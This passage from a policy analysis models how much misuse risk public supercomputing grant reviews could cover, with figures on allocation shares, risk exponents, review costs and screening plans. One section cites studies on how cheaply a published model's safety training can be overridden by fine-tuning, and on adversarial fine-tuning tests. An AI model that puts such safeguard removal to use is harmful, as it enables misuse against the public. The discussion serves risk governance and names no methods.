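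These percentages are much lower than XSEDE's, where panel-reviewed grants made up 89% of the time awarded. The remaining 41% of Canadian CPU capacity was available to other users. Any researcher with an account can run jobs on any of the systems without applying for an allocation. These jobs have lower priority and no guaranteed amount of time, but the Alliance says many groups without an allocation use at least 200 core-years, the competition's minimum.

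That minimum is higher than ACCESS's Discover ceiling. A Canadian group can therefore use more computing time than a Discover project can, without writing the one page that Discover requires or splitting its work. The capacity left over in 2025 was enough for about 1,400 groups to use 200 core-years each.

Reviewing every award in the competition would have covered most of the Alliance's CPU capacity from 2016 to 2024, when the competition allocated between 75% and 82% of it each year. Then the capacity tripled. The competition gave out more than twice as many core-years as in 2024, but its share fell from 81% to 59%. The share fell because of the new hardware, with no change in the review rules and no drop in the number of applications.

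The figure varies even more from one machine to another. The competition allocated 34% of the CPU capacity on Nibi, a cluster at the University of Waterloo, and 113% on Narval, in Quebec. An allocation above 100% means the Alliance promised more time than the machine could supply. Reviewing the competition's grants would cover nearly all the planned CPU work on Narval and about a third of Nibi's CPU capacity.

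Shares of capacity can differ from shares of actual use. If the winners used all their time and a tenth of the cores were idle, the competition's projects would account for about 66% of actual CPU use. The 70% for GPUs may instead be too high as a share of actual use, because the Alliance says applicants usually ask for more GPU time than they need and then underuse it.

Merit review also covers fewer applications than the total suggests. Fast-track renewals, and some shared research platforms with multi-year awards, get only a technical review. If a risk reviewer added a question to the scientific assessment, it would not cover these applications.

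The Alliance lists every award in a spreadsheet separate from its annual report, and the report doesn't give the largest award, the median or the share that went to the top awards. According to the University of Alberta's *RAC Annual Reports*, the 2026 results are also out. They would show whether the competition's share recovered or stayed near 59%.

Canada also subsidises computing for companies through its AI Compute Access Fund. In May 2026 the government announced $66 million for 44 companies, according to refdesk.ca's *Ottawa Awards $66M to 44 AI Companies* (2026). These awards are money, so they can't be compared directly with grants of time, but they average $1.5 million per company, while the Alliance values its 200-core-year minimum at about $22,000. Like INCITE, the fund has few enough recipients that a reviewer could look at all of them. The largest and median awards would show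 whether a few companies received most of the money.

### What floors, ceilings and default access do to the top share

Much of the difference between these programmes follows from their rules. A minimum and a maximum grant size limit how concentrated a programme can be, whoever applies. Suppose the largest grant is *r* times the smallest. The largest fraction *p* of grants holds the greatest possible share if all of them are at the maximum and all the others are at the minimum. That share is

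*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

On Frontier, the largest INCITE grant is 5.6 times the smallest. The largest quarter of grants could therefore hold at most about 65% of the computing time, and it holds 37%. For that share to reach 94%, as in XSEDE, the largest grant would have to be at least 47 times the smallest. If INCITE kept every Frontier grant between 500,000 and 1,000,000 node-hours, the largest quarter could hold at most 40%.

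ACCESS's rules allow extreme concentration because Maximize has no programme-wide ceiling and an Explore project can be tiny. A funder could make ACCESS's distribution look like INCITE's by moving all the Explore, Discover and Accelerate grants into a separate programme, even though the same people would still be using the same machines. Anyone comparing top shares therefore has to check whether small users are inside the programme, in another programme or on the machine without any grant.

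Default access also lowers coverage, by reducing the programme's share of the machine. The fraction of a machine's time under review is that share multiplied by the reviewed grants' share of the programme. INCITE gets 60% of Frontier's available time, so reviewing its 13 largest grants there would cover about 22% of that time, and reviewing all 51 would cover 60%. Reviewing every CPU award in the Canadian competition would cover 59% of capacity.

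The remaining time is easier to review at Oak Ridge, because it goes to ALCC and other approved projects, whose applications a risk reviewer could ask to see. In Canada there may be no application, so a reviewer would have to start from accounts and usage records. The reviewer could, for instance, ask any group that passed 200 core-years to describe its work, but by then the group would already have done much of the computing.

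The European Union's EuroHPC programme, the UK's AI Research Resource and the IndiaAI Mission also provide computing for AI. Their minimum and maximum grant sizes and default access may differ from those of XSEDE and INCITE, so neither XSEDE's 94% nor INCITE's 37% is a safe guess for the share of computing time held by the largest quarter of their grants.

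## How much of the risk a share of computing time represents

Reviewing the largest 5% of XSEDE's grants would have covered 69% of its computing time. The share of expected harm covered could have been much higher or lower than that, depending on how quickly harm grows with the size of a grant. People who want to review by size and people who worry about small grants disagree mainly about this growth rate. The model below illustrates its effect with numbers. It was made for this comparison and is not a published method.

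### From the size of a grant to its expected harm

A grant's expected harm is the chance that somebody misuses it multiplied by the damage they would do. Assume that this grows as the grant's size raised to a power *b*, the risk exponent:

expected harm = *k* × size^*b*

The constant *k* is the same for every grant, so it doesn't affect any grant's share of the total.

In the earlier programme of ten grants, the Maximize grant of 18 million credits was 45 times as large as each Explore grant. It also carries 45 times the expected harm if *b* is 1, about 6.7 times (the square root of 45) if *b* is 0.5, and the same expected harm if *b* is 0. Reviewing that one grant covers 72% of the programme's expected harm when *b* is 1, which equals the grant's share of computing time. The review covers 37% when *b* is 0.5 and 10% when *b* is 0, where coverage equals the share of grants reviewed. If *b*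 is above 1, harm grows faster than computing time, and at 1.5 the one review covers 90%.

The exponent *b* is the sum of two exponents, one for how the chance of misuse changes with grant size and one for how the damage changes. Suppose damage grows as size to the power 0.7, but the chance of misuse varies as size to the power −0.2 because large grants go to better-known teams. Then *b* is 0.7 − 0.2, or 0.5. It would be negative if the teams with large grants were so much more trustworthy that their grants carried less expected harm than small ones.

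A programme with thousands of grants needs a formula. In the lognormal bell curve used earlier, with its spread σ, the largest fraction *p* of grants lies more than *z* standard deviations above the middle. Multiplying the height of the curve at each size by the expected harm of a grant that size gives a second curve, which shows where the harm is. The second curve is a bell of the same width, but its middle is *b*σ standard deviations further to the right. The review line is therefore only *z* − *b*σ standard deviations above the new middle, and the share of harm beyond it is

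Φ(*b*σ − *z*)

When *b* is 1, this is the earlier formula for the share of computing time. With the σ of 2.23 that matches XSEDE's mean and median, it gives these figures for the share of expected harm that a review covers:

| Risk exponent *b* | Review the top 1% | Review the top 5% | Review the top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 85% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 46% | 72% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 30% | 67% |
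| 0 | 1% | 5% | 25% |

The lognormal curve overestimates XSEDE's largest grants, which matters most when *b* is high. Cutting the curve off at 150 million SUs, roughly the largest possible XSEDE grant, lowers the share of risk covered by the top 5% of grants from 96% to 93% when *b* is 1.5, and from 72% to 69% when *b* is 1. The 69% figure matches the actual record from Simakov and colleagues. These corrections are much smaller than the effect of changing *b*.

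### Why coverage falls so fast

The other 95% of grants outnumber the top 5% by 19 to 1, so the top 5% carry most of the expected harm only if their average grant carries more than 19 times as much as the average grant in the rest. When *b* is 1, that ratio is about 49, so the top 5% carry most of the expected harm. When *b* is 0.5, the ratio is only about eight, and the smaller grants together carry most of it. The two groups carry equal shares when *b* is about 0.74.

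When *b* is 1, half of the expected harm is in grants above about 7 million SUs. When *b* is 0.5, that halfway point drops to about 600,000 SUs, well below the top 5% cutoff of roughly 2 million SUs on this curve.

The exponent *b* matters less in a programme whose grants are fairly similar in size. The largest quarter of INCITE's grants on Frontier would cover 37% of the harm if *b* were 1 and 25% if it were 0.

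A programme can use more than one exponent, since different harms may scale differently with computing time. If half of its expected harm were proportional to computing time and the other half were the same for every grant, reviewing the largest 5% of grants would cover 72% of the first half and 5% of the second, or about 39% of the total.

### Harm that needs a minimum amount of computing

Risk may not rise smoothly with computing time. Some harms might be impossible below a certain amount of computing, for instance if they require an AI model that can't be trained with less. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests give no credit for near misses. But if a dangerous task can only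 succeed or fail, a near miss may do little damage.

If the review line is at or below the step, the review covers all of the harm, but it may also include many grants that could not have caused any. If the step is at the top 1% of grants and the review covers the top 5%, four in five reviews would be unnecessary.

If the step is below the line, coverage depends on how many grants lie between the two. Suppose the line is at 2 million SUs and the step, where harm becomes possible, is at 200,000. About 27% of grants on the XSEDE curve are above that step. If they are all equally dangerous, reviewing the top 5% covers 5/27 of the harm, or about 19%. With a step at 20,000 SUs, it covers about 8%. If harm instead keeps growing with grant size above the step, with a *b* of 1, the review covers 76% in the first case and 72% in the second.

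The legal thresholds roughly suggest where a step might be, although legislators chose them to pick out models for scrutiny and not from measurements of where harm begins. The EU's 10²⁵ operations would take almost 9 million hours on an A100 chip at full speed. That is more than twice the GPU time that all 90 Maximize projects received in ACCESS's 2024 round, so no single project could cause a harm that needed this much training. Biden's threshold for biological models was a hundredth of the EU's, or nearly 90,000 GPU-hours.

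Improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 30-fold increase in training compute. To allow for them, Pistillo and colleagues suggest setting the line lower than the step, as a safety buffer. A 30-fold buffer would put the line for biology at about 3,000 GPU-hours, so many ordinary AI projects would need a review.

### What larger training runs buy

The best support for a high exponent comes from the most capable AI models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimated how much of each score came from training compute, from techniques shared across the field, and from techniques particular to one developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for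 80–90% of the differences in performance. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start.

Compute was a much weaker guide to capability away from the frontier. It explained 32% of the variation across all the models, while nearly half came from factors specific to individual models. Even after allowing for the developer and the release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Most public grants are far below the frontier, so a reviewer who ranked those AI projects by computing time would often misjudge which would produce the more capable model.

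Capability also rises much more slowly than compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale, where GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Among models built the same way, each doubling of compute added roughly the same number of points. Ho and colleagues also found that the score predicts a model's "time horizon" fairly well, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

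Their two results together imply that a model's time horizon grows roughly as training compute to the power 0.62. If harm were proportional to time horizon, *b* would be 0.62 and reviewing the top 5% of grants would cover about 40% of the expected harm. The exponent ranges from 0.44 to 0.74 across the three model families Ho and colleagues used, which would put coverage between 26% and 50%. Ho and colleagues don't make this calculation, and there is no particular reason to think that harm is proportional to time horizon. A model that can work alone for two days might be far more than twice as dangerous as one that can work for a day, or no more dangerous if the harmful task takes an hour. Knowing exactly how compute affects capability would therefore not be enough to determine *b*.

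### The same capability for less computing

Developers need less compute each year to reach any given level of capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, but they could not rule out anything from no change to a 50-fold fall. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The highest of the three estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. At that rate, the requirement would halve every two months.

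These estimates are shaky because few developers disclose how much compute they use and because tests become too easy within a year or two. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run.

Results on one test show what such a fall could mean for grants. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesswork, had used about 10²³·¹ operations. Two years later, a major developer's model reached that score with 10²¹·⁴, a 50-fold reduction. On an A100 running at full speed, the earlier model would take about 110,000 GPU-hours, or two and a half times the average Maximize grant, and the later one about 2,200, or a twentieth of the average grant. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, they found a reduction of nearly 8,000-fold.

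*b* need not fall too. If every project can do ten times as much with its computing time, each one is in effect ten times as large, and the ratios between them stay the same. Under the smooth model with *b* = 1, the top 5% would still account for 72% of the harm, though the total harm might be much greater.

In the step case, coverage does fall as training needs less computing time. If the step starts at the review line and then drops tenfold, coverage falls from 100% to 19%, assuming that every grant above the step is equally dangerous. The tenfold drop would take about two years if requirements fell threefold a year, one year if they fell tenfold a year, and seven months if they fell 60-fold a year. *The Closing Window* notes that thresholds would stop working altogether if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

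Some lawyers and researchers have proposed adjusting thresholds as algorithms improve, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could, for example, refer to 10²⁵ operations "at 2023 efficiency". Pistillo and colleagues say there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment. The spread of estimates above shows how much two honest calculations could differ.

Whether *b* itself changes depends on who gains most from better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that the largest users do. Earlier researchers had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from a small model one at a time, added estimates from other studies, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Most of the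 rest seemed to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with scale. In their experiments, the transformer was about six times as efficient as older designs at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continued at larger scales, large grants would gain more than small ones and *b* would rise.

Their largest experiments used models with under 30 million parameters, so applying the result to modern models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The result also leaves out most of the gains from better data, including those from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. According to Epoch AI, the language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps small projects because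 somebody else has already trained the large model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that having a fixed amount of compute might lead researchers to find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

### Whether danger depends on being ahead

Leading developers also use about five times as much compute each year as the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. AI chip performance per dollar grows by about 49% a year. At these rates, if a public programme replaced its machine every four years at the same cost, the new one would be about five times as powerful as the old one, while leading training runs would have grown about 600-fold.

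Projects on public machines can therefore match more and more older capabilities while falling further behind the best current models. Which of these trends matters depends on the harm. A model that can design a certain toxin is no safer because better models exist, unless those models help people defend against the toxin. For harms like this, small grants become more dangerous over time. An attack on well-defended software, however, may work only if the attacker's model is about as good as the defender's, so even a Maximize grant may not be enough to train a useful model from scratch.

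Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year to what a fixed amount of compute can achieve, while the frontier advances by about 0.55. At 0.3 points a year, someone who received the same grant every year would need about three and a half years to gain as much as developers did between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This estimate is also very uncertain, and the wait could be anywhere from two to ten years.

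Running a model is getting cheaper, as is training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Harm that comes from running many copies of an existing model, such as mass phishing, may still grow in proportion to the computing time used, but a small grant is enough to run more copies each year.

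### Starting from somebody else's model

*Token Buncher* (2025), a study of how to protect published models against harmful fine-tuning, found that overriding a model's safety training took hundreds of times less computing than ordinary instruction tuning, which took at most a few thousand GPU-hours. Even a small public grant would be enough to override the safety training. If the harm requires only a model that complies with harmful requests, the size of the grant hardly matters, and *b* is close to 0.

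Someone willing to do harm may not be able to, though. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an adversary could make the larger one by training it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes this adversary as a technically skilled group with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. At $1.80 an hour, $1 million buys more than 550,000 GPU-hours, about 12 times the average Maximize grant. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model did not reach the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, even with the company's own advanced training methods.

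Neither a student with an Explore grant nor a team with a typical Maximize grant was likely to bring that model up to OpenAI's danger level by training it further. This is weak evidence about *b*, because a ratio between two very small risks is hard to estimate. It also applies only to one model from 2025. Larger grants would matter more if a later published model started just below the danger level, because the amount of extra training could decide whether someone crossed it. Grant size would matter much less if the model started above that level, because anyone able to run it would already have the capability.

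Specialised biological tools fit the size rule least well. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how far compute predicts their capabilities. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an earlier index that rated 57 leading tools by their potential for misuse. That index put 13 in the "Red" category of highest concern and another 15 in "Amber", which calls for case-by-case review. Several of the 13 have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. A reviewer could ask what software a project will run and check it against such ratings, which would be more informative for these tools than the number of hours requested.

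### Why this evidence doesn't measure the exponent for public grants

All of this research concerns what people could do with a given amount of computing, but the risk exponent also depends on what grant holders do with it. If nobody with a Maximize grant would ever misuse it, those grants would carry no risk even if they were large enough to train extremely dangerous models. None of the studies compares holders of large and small grants on their honesty or on the chance that someone steals their accounts.

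The studies also measure single training runs, while a grant may go to many small experiments or to simulations that train no model. A single exponent fitted to a whole programme would average over these different uses.

### Misuse incidents by size of grant

Records of past misuse would be more direct evidence. No public computing programme appears to publish its incidents by size of grant, although the centres probably hold much of the information needed. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use* already defines some misuse by forbidding people to use allocated resources for financial gain or any unlawful purpose, or to get around security controls. In *Cybersecurity*, ACCESS also asks users to report stolen identities, infected computers and other people using their accounts. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois has a policy of logging every security alert in an internal ticket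 system, and staff could in principle match those tickets to the grants involved.

Much less information is public. *XSEDE security risk assessment final report* (Slagell, 2012) sets out the risks and remedies from a year-long assessment of XSEDE, but the files are closed to the public. NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes investigations by type of wrongdoing, such as misuse of NSF funds. A newer NSF-funded project, AICyberLake, plans to release real security data from national computing centres so that researchers can build better ways to detect attacks. According to its website, instructions for access will follow. The data would help estimate *b* only if it linked each incident to a grant.

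According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), an authorised user of two NSF-funded supercomputing centres mined about 78 bitcoins with time allocated to research projects, at an estimated cost of more than $152,000. One centre noticed an unusual weekend connection to a site abroad, which the user said was research. The centre warned the other centres, a second one found more mining, and both froze the accounts of the user's whole research group. Investigators found too little evidence of unauthorised access to prosecute, and the user eventually agreed to a voluntary exclusion and community service.

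The memorandum doesn't give the size of the grants. Even if it did, bitcoin mining would be a poor guide to other kinds of harm. A miner steals computing time, so the loss grows in proportion to the time used, which pushes *b* towards 1, but the damage done by someone designing a toxin need not grow that way.

Outside attackers make the records even harder to interpret. In May 2020, EGI (2020), a European federation of computing centres, reported that intruders had attacked several supercomputers across Europe and had in some cases installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Reviewers cannot predict from a grant's original purpose what a thief will do with a stolen account. The damage may also have little to do with the size of the grant. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, described an intrusion that took one computing centre 30 to 40 person-months of work and cost it the equivalent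 of 10% of its investment in computing, mostly because staff had to investigate and reinstall its systems.

### What incident data could show

To estimate *b*, a programme would need the number of grants in each size class as well as the number of incidents. Suppose it had 20 incidents among 10,000 small grants and four among 500 large grants, each 100 times the size of a small one. Most of the incidents involved small grants, but their rate was 0.2%, compared with 0.8% for large grants. A fourfold increase in the rate for a 100-fold increase in size gives an exponent of ln 4 / ln 100, or about 0.3. This exponent covers only how often misuse happens. If incidents on large grants also did more damage, the programme would have to add the exponent for damage to get *b*.

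Twenty-four incidents would be too few to estimate *b* precisely, since chance alone would give a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.53. If damage didn't depend on grant size, reviewing the top 5% of grants in a programme with XSEDE's spread of allocations would then cover between 7% and 32% of the harm. The estimate would still be useful, because it would make the 72% expected if *b* were 1 look unlikely for that kind of misuse.

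Some misuse is easier to detect, which could bias the estimate of *b* in either direction. Staff may notice mining on a large grant because it uses so much of the machine, while a student who uses 200 GPU-hours to work on a toxin leaves nothing unusual in the usage records. This would make *b* look higher than it is. But a miner might hide more easily inside a project that always uses thousands of processors, which would make *b* look lower. Staff would need to record how they discovered each incident and whether the culprit was an authorised user or an intruder. The random checks described earlier would help, because they are equally likely to find misuse whether or not it shows up in the machine's usage.

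Catastrophic misuse would still be the hardest kind to estimate. A programme might run for decades without a case, and reviewers could not tell from a hundred cases of bitcoin mining which grants a future attacker would use.

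## What review costs and how a fixed budget could be divided

A programme has to divide its reviewers' time even if it doesn't know how harm grows with grant size. XSEDE's procedures show roughly how much reviewing one large programme did, and its grant records show how much computing time each review would have covered.

### How XSEDE spent its reviewers' time

Four staff members, who filled the equivalent of 2.6 full-time posts, ran XSEDE's review process, according to its guide to allocation practices and procedures (XSEDE, 2019). Each quarter they handled more than 400 requests for computing time and about 500 smaller matters, such as extensions and transfers between machines. They spent most of their effort on each quarter's 200 to 250 large requests, because those projects did about 95% of the computing.

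A panel of about 60 volunteer scientists reviewed most of the large requests. Each volunteer had about a month to read proposals, usually no more than nine, before a one-day meeting that 40 to 50 of them attended. The panel could discuss only 150 to 175 proposals in a day, so XSEDE had two technical staff members review each of the smallest ones, typically under 1 million core-hours, outside the meeting. Medium-sized requests went to one of three parallel sessions. Requests for 10 million core-hours or more got three to five reviewers and a discussion by the full panel. XSEDE's manual for reviewers, which is two months older, gives slightly different numbers: about 40 volunteers with up to ten proposals each, and two to four reviewers per request.

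Even large requests got little time at the meeting. If all three sessions had run side by side for eight hours, 160 proposals would have had nine minutes each. Travel, hotels and catering cost about $37,600 per meeting, or roughly $235 per proposal. XSEDE paid the volunteers' expenses but not their time. It didn't appoint a permanent chair because it thought the preparation would be too much to ask of a volunteer.

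There seem to be no published figures on how long each review took. According to NSF's *Reviewing for the U.S. National Science Foundation*, reviewing for NSF can take up to 40 hours. An XSEDE volunteer who spent 40 hours on nine proposals would have averaged about four and a half hours on each, including the meeting. Fifty volunteers doing this four times a year would have given 8,000 hours, about what four full-time employees work in a year.

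ACCESS asks less of each volunteer than XSEDE did. According to ACCESS's *Get Involved*, Maximize reviewers read three to five proposals at each of two online meetings, or at most about ten a year. An XSEDE volunteer who attended three meetings could have read 27. Accelerate reviewers have two weeks to respond to each request. ACCESS is looking for more volunteers for both panels.

In one 2024 round, ACCESS (2024) received 91 Maximize proposals from 58 principal investigators. If each proposal had three reviewers and each reviewer had four proposals, the round needed about 68 volunteers. A risk review of the project leaders would have covered only 58 people.

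Reviewers may have some room to shift effort from merit to risk. XSEDE's guide includes a sample letter telling applicants that together they had requested more than three times the available computing time. By contrast, ACCESS (2025) reported that the average Maximize project in the round that closed in September 2024 got 90% of what it asked for, and that the machines could take more work. A panel with less rationing to do could spend some of its time on risk, though ACCESS didn't recruit panel members for that purpose.

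### Why good merit review isn't evidence of good risk review

XSEDE's reviewers rated each request on a scale from Excellent to Reject. According to the reviewer manual, analysis of these ratings helped show that different panel members judged requests consistently. But the reviewers assessed methods, research plans and efficient use of the machines, so their consistency is no evidence that they would have caught misuse.

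Some features of merit review might even be unhelpful in a risk review. The conflict-of-interest rules barred panel members from reviewing requests from their own institution or from recent collaborators. These rules keep merit review fair, but they exclude the people most likely to know that a colleague has been behaving strangely. A risk reviewer would need some way to ask them.

XSEDE's checks on small requests took little effort. They were much like the ones ACCESS makes today, plus a quick web search to confirm the PI's identity. XSEDE aimed to finish them within ten business days and approved most requests. It also had an easy way to stop former students from keeping their access. When a project came up for renewal, the PI had to confirm which users should stay, and XSEDE removed all of them if the PI didn't respond.

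### How much computing time one review covers

The 2011–2016 totals from Simakov and colleagues show how quickly the computing time covered by each extra review falls. A typical review in each group would cover computing time equal to that group's average grant size.

| Grants, by size | Number | SUs covered per review |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% | 133 | 21 million |
| Next 4% | 529 | 5 million |
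| Rest of the largest quarter | 2,863 | 700,000 |
| All smaller grants | 9,701 | 50,000 |

One review in the top 1% covers as much computing time as about 430 reviews of grants below the largest quarter.

This overstates the advantage of reviewing large grants, because large proposals take longer to read. If a large grant needs four reviewers and a small one needs one, each reviewer of the large grant covers about 107 times as much computing time. The gap could be much narrower for risk review, since a Maximize request runs to ten pages plus performance data, while an Explore request is only an abstract. If the large request took 50 times as long to read, an hour spent on large grants would cover only about nine times as much computing time as an hour spent on small ones. If every grant were also equally risky, regardless of size, the hour spent on large grants would cover a fiftieth as much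 harm.

### Two ways to spend 662 reviews

Suppose XSEDE could have carried out 662 risk reviews over those five and a half years, or about 30 a quarter. Assume for now that every review takes the same effort and that reviewers always recognise a dangerous project.

If XSEDE had used all 662 reviews on the largest 5% of grants, it would have covered 69% of the computing time. It could instead have reviewed the largest 133 grants and picked the other 529 at random from the remaining 13,093. The largest 133 hold about 36% of the time, and the random reviews would cover about 4% of the remaining time, for a total of 38%.

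If every grant is equally risky, both plans cover 5% of the expected harm, because both review 662 of 13,226 grants. The mixed plan therefore covers 31 percentage points less of the computing time and no more of the expected harm, even though assuming equal risk favours reviewing small grants. It would cover more harm only if small grants were riskier than large ones.

The mixed plan might still prevent more harm by deterring people. If XSEDE reviewed only the top 5% and people knew it, anyone with a small grant could be sure of escaping review. Under the mixed plan, they would have a 4% chance of being picked. Suppose this deterred one in 20 of the people outside the top 1% who would otherwise have misused their grants. If every grant carried equal risk, the mixed plan would prevent nearly 10% of the harm instead of 5%. If harm were proportional to computing time, the mixed plan would have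 to deter about half of these people to prevent as much harm as reviewing the top 5%. A 4% chance of review seems unlikely to deter that many, and some of those it did deter would rent computing time elsewhere.

If reviewers recognise only half of the dangerous projects, both plans prevent half as much harm, but their ranking stays the same. The plans are also slightly unrealistic, because nobody could have known in 2011 which grants would be the largest by 2016. XSEDE would have had to set a threshold instead, probably at around 2 million SUs, and the number of reviews would have varied from quarter to quarter.

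The assumption that every review takes the same effort matters more. If a small grant took a quarter as long to review as a large one, the effort for 529 large reviews would be enough for 2,116 small ones. The mixed plan would then cover 17% of the harm if every grant is equally risky, compared with 5% for reviewing the top 5%. But a short review of a short abstract would probably miss more.

### Adding a quick screen

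A programme could take this further by giving small grants a very quick check and fully reviewing only those that look worrying. A keyword search, a language model or a staff member with a checklist could do the quick check.

Suppose XSEDE had fully reviewed its 662 largest grants and screened the other 12,564. If each screen costs a twentieth as much as a full review, the screening costs as much as 628 full reviews and nearly doubles the budget. Suppose also that the screen flags 30% of the dangerous grants it checks and that full reviews then confirm them. If every grant is equally risky, coverage rises from 5% to about 34%, because the screen catches 30% of the 95% of harm that reviewing only the largest grants would have missed. If harm is proportional to computing time, coverage rises from 69% to 78%.

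The cost of a twentieth and the catch rate of 30% are illustrative assumptions. A screen based on abstracts might catch far less than 30%, since applicants can disguise their plans.

The software for a risk screen largely exists. XRAS, the system that handles applications for ACCESS, can send a proposal through several rounds of review, for instance with scientists judging its merit before the computing centres judge whether it suits their machines (Hart et al., 2024). XSEDE, ACCESS and the NAIRR pilot have all used this feature, and a risk screen could be one more round. The XRAS team needed only about a week to set up a new version of the system for the NAIRR pilot. Finding people to follow up the flagged proposals would probably be harder than changing the software.

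### What false alarms do to the budget

So far we have assumed that the screen flags only dangerous grants, which no real screen would manage. If it also flagged 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have about 628 more grants to examine. The total workload would then equal 1,918 full reviews: 662 for the largest grants, 628 for the screening and 628 for the false alarms.

A screen is worthwhile only if it catches more harm than the same effort would catch through full reviews. Let *c* be the cost of screening one grant as a fraction of a full review, *f* the fraction of grants that the screen flags, and *s* the fraction of dangerous grants that it catches. Each grant in the screen costs *c* + *f* reviews on average. Full reviews of randomly chosen small grants would cover a share of the harm equal to the share of grants reviewed, so the screen does better when

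*s* > *c* + *f*

If screening a grant takes 5% of the effort of a full review, and the screen flags 5% of grants for full review with a catch rate of 30%, it catches three times as much as random full reviews would for the same effort. At a catch rate of 10%, the two methods would catch the same amount.

The formula also shows why a catch rate means little without a false alarm rate. A screen that flagged a random 30% of grants would catch 30% of the dangerous ones. It would cost 35% as much as reviewing everything, so the programme would do better to skip the screen and choose grants for full review at random.

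The table compares five plans, and those that use a screen have 5% false alarms. The three right-hand columns give the share of expected harm covered for three values of the risk exponent *b*. Harm is proportional to computing time when *b* is 1, and every grant is equally risky when *b* is 0. The middle of these three columns uses the lognormal curve, and the other two use XSEDE's actual totals.

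| Plan | Cost in full reviews | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review the largest 662 | 662 | 69% | 30% | 5% |
| Review the largest 133 and 529 others at random | 662 | 38% | 15% | 5% |
| Review the largest 133 and screen the next 5,290 | 662 | 54% | 32% | 13% |
| Review the largest 662 and screen all the others | 1,918 | 78% | 51% | 34% |
| Review the largest 1,918 | 1,918 | 80% or more | 52% | 15% |

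At either budget, screening and reviewing purely by size cover about the same amount of harm when *b* is around 0.5. Reviewing by size covers more when *b* is higher, and screening covers more when it is lower. With the larger budget, a programme that is unsure about *b* has a good reason to screen. If harm is proportional to computing time, screening covers a few percentage points less than reviewing by size, perhaps ten, but if every grant is equally risky, it covers more than twice as much.

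The choice is harder with 662 reviews. Moving effort from the largest grants to a screen loses 15 percentage points when *b* is 1 and gains eight when *b* is 0. The random plan does worse than the screen in every column, though random reviews also help a programme estimate how common misuse is.

If the screen's catch rate were 10%, lower than assumed, the plan that screens all the smaller grants would cover about 15% of the harm when *b* is 0, the same as reviewing the largest 1,918 grants. At the two higher values of *b*, the plan would cover less of the harm than reviewing those 1,918.

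### How large the bill would be

If a full review took four hours, a screen that took a twentieth of the time would last 12 minutes per grant. The 1,918-review plan would then take about 1,400 hours a year, including the false alarms, or roughly three-quarters of a full-time job on top of the 2.6 posts XSEDE already had for allocations. At $100 an hour, it would cost about $140,000 a year, slightly less than XSEDE's four panel meetings.

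A programme of this size could probably afford that, but few people can judge dangerous work in all three of biology, cybersecurity and AI, so it would probably need several specialists for a few hours each week rather than one person. The four hours are also a guess based on merit review. A specialist might clear a weather simulation in five minutes and spend a week on a difficult virology case.

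Reviewers could spend much less time on false alarms if they could dismiss most of them quickly. Suppose a reviewer could clear nine out of ten in 15 minutes each and needed four hours only for the tenth. The 628 false alarms would then take as much time as about 100 full reviews, and the whole plan would take as much time as about 1,390 full reviews instead of 1,918.

Using a language model for the first reading would lower its cost further. The screen would have covered about 2,300 grants a year over XSEDE's five and a half years, and most small applications are short. If screening cost almost nothing, the programme would pay mainly for people to check what the model flagged. At a 5% flag rate and a 30% catch rate, each full review prompted by the screen would cover six times as much harm as a random full review. Letting the model flag more grants should raise the catch rate but would take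 more of the reviewers' time.

The work of reviewing would grow as more people applied. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada received 366 applications to its competition in 2016 and 702 in 2025, despite raising the minimum size in 2024. Reviewing the 120 largest grants each year takes about the same work however many small grants a programme makes, but screening takes more work as small grants increase. Another 13,226 small grants at XSEDE would have added the equivalent of about 1,320 reviews, half for the screening and half for the false alarms.

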